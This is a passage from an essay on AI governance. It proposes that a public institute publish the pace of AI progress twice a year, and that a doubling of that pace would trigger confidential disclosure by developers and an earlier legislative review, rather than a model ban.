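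Because of these problems, a rate of progress is a poor trigger for banning a model, but it is acceptable for duties that would impose little burden after a false alarm. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might sensibly trigger less demanding measures, and thinks third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. A legislature could name a public institute, a fixed set of tasks and a baseline period, and require the institute to publish the pace of progress twice a year. If the pace doubled from the baseline, developers would have to give the institute confidential access to their internal measurements and forecasts, and legislators would have to bring forward their next review of the law.
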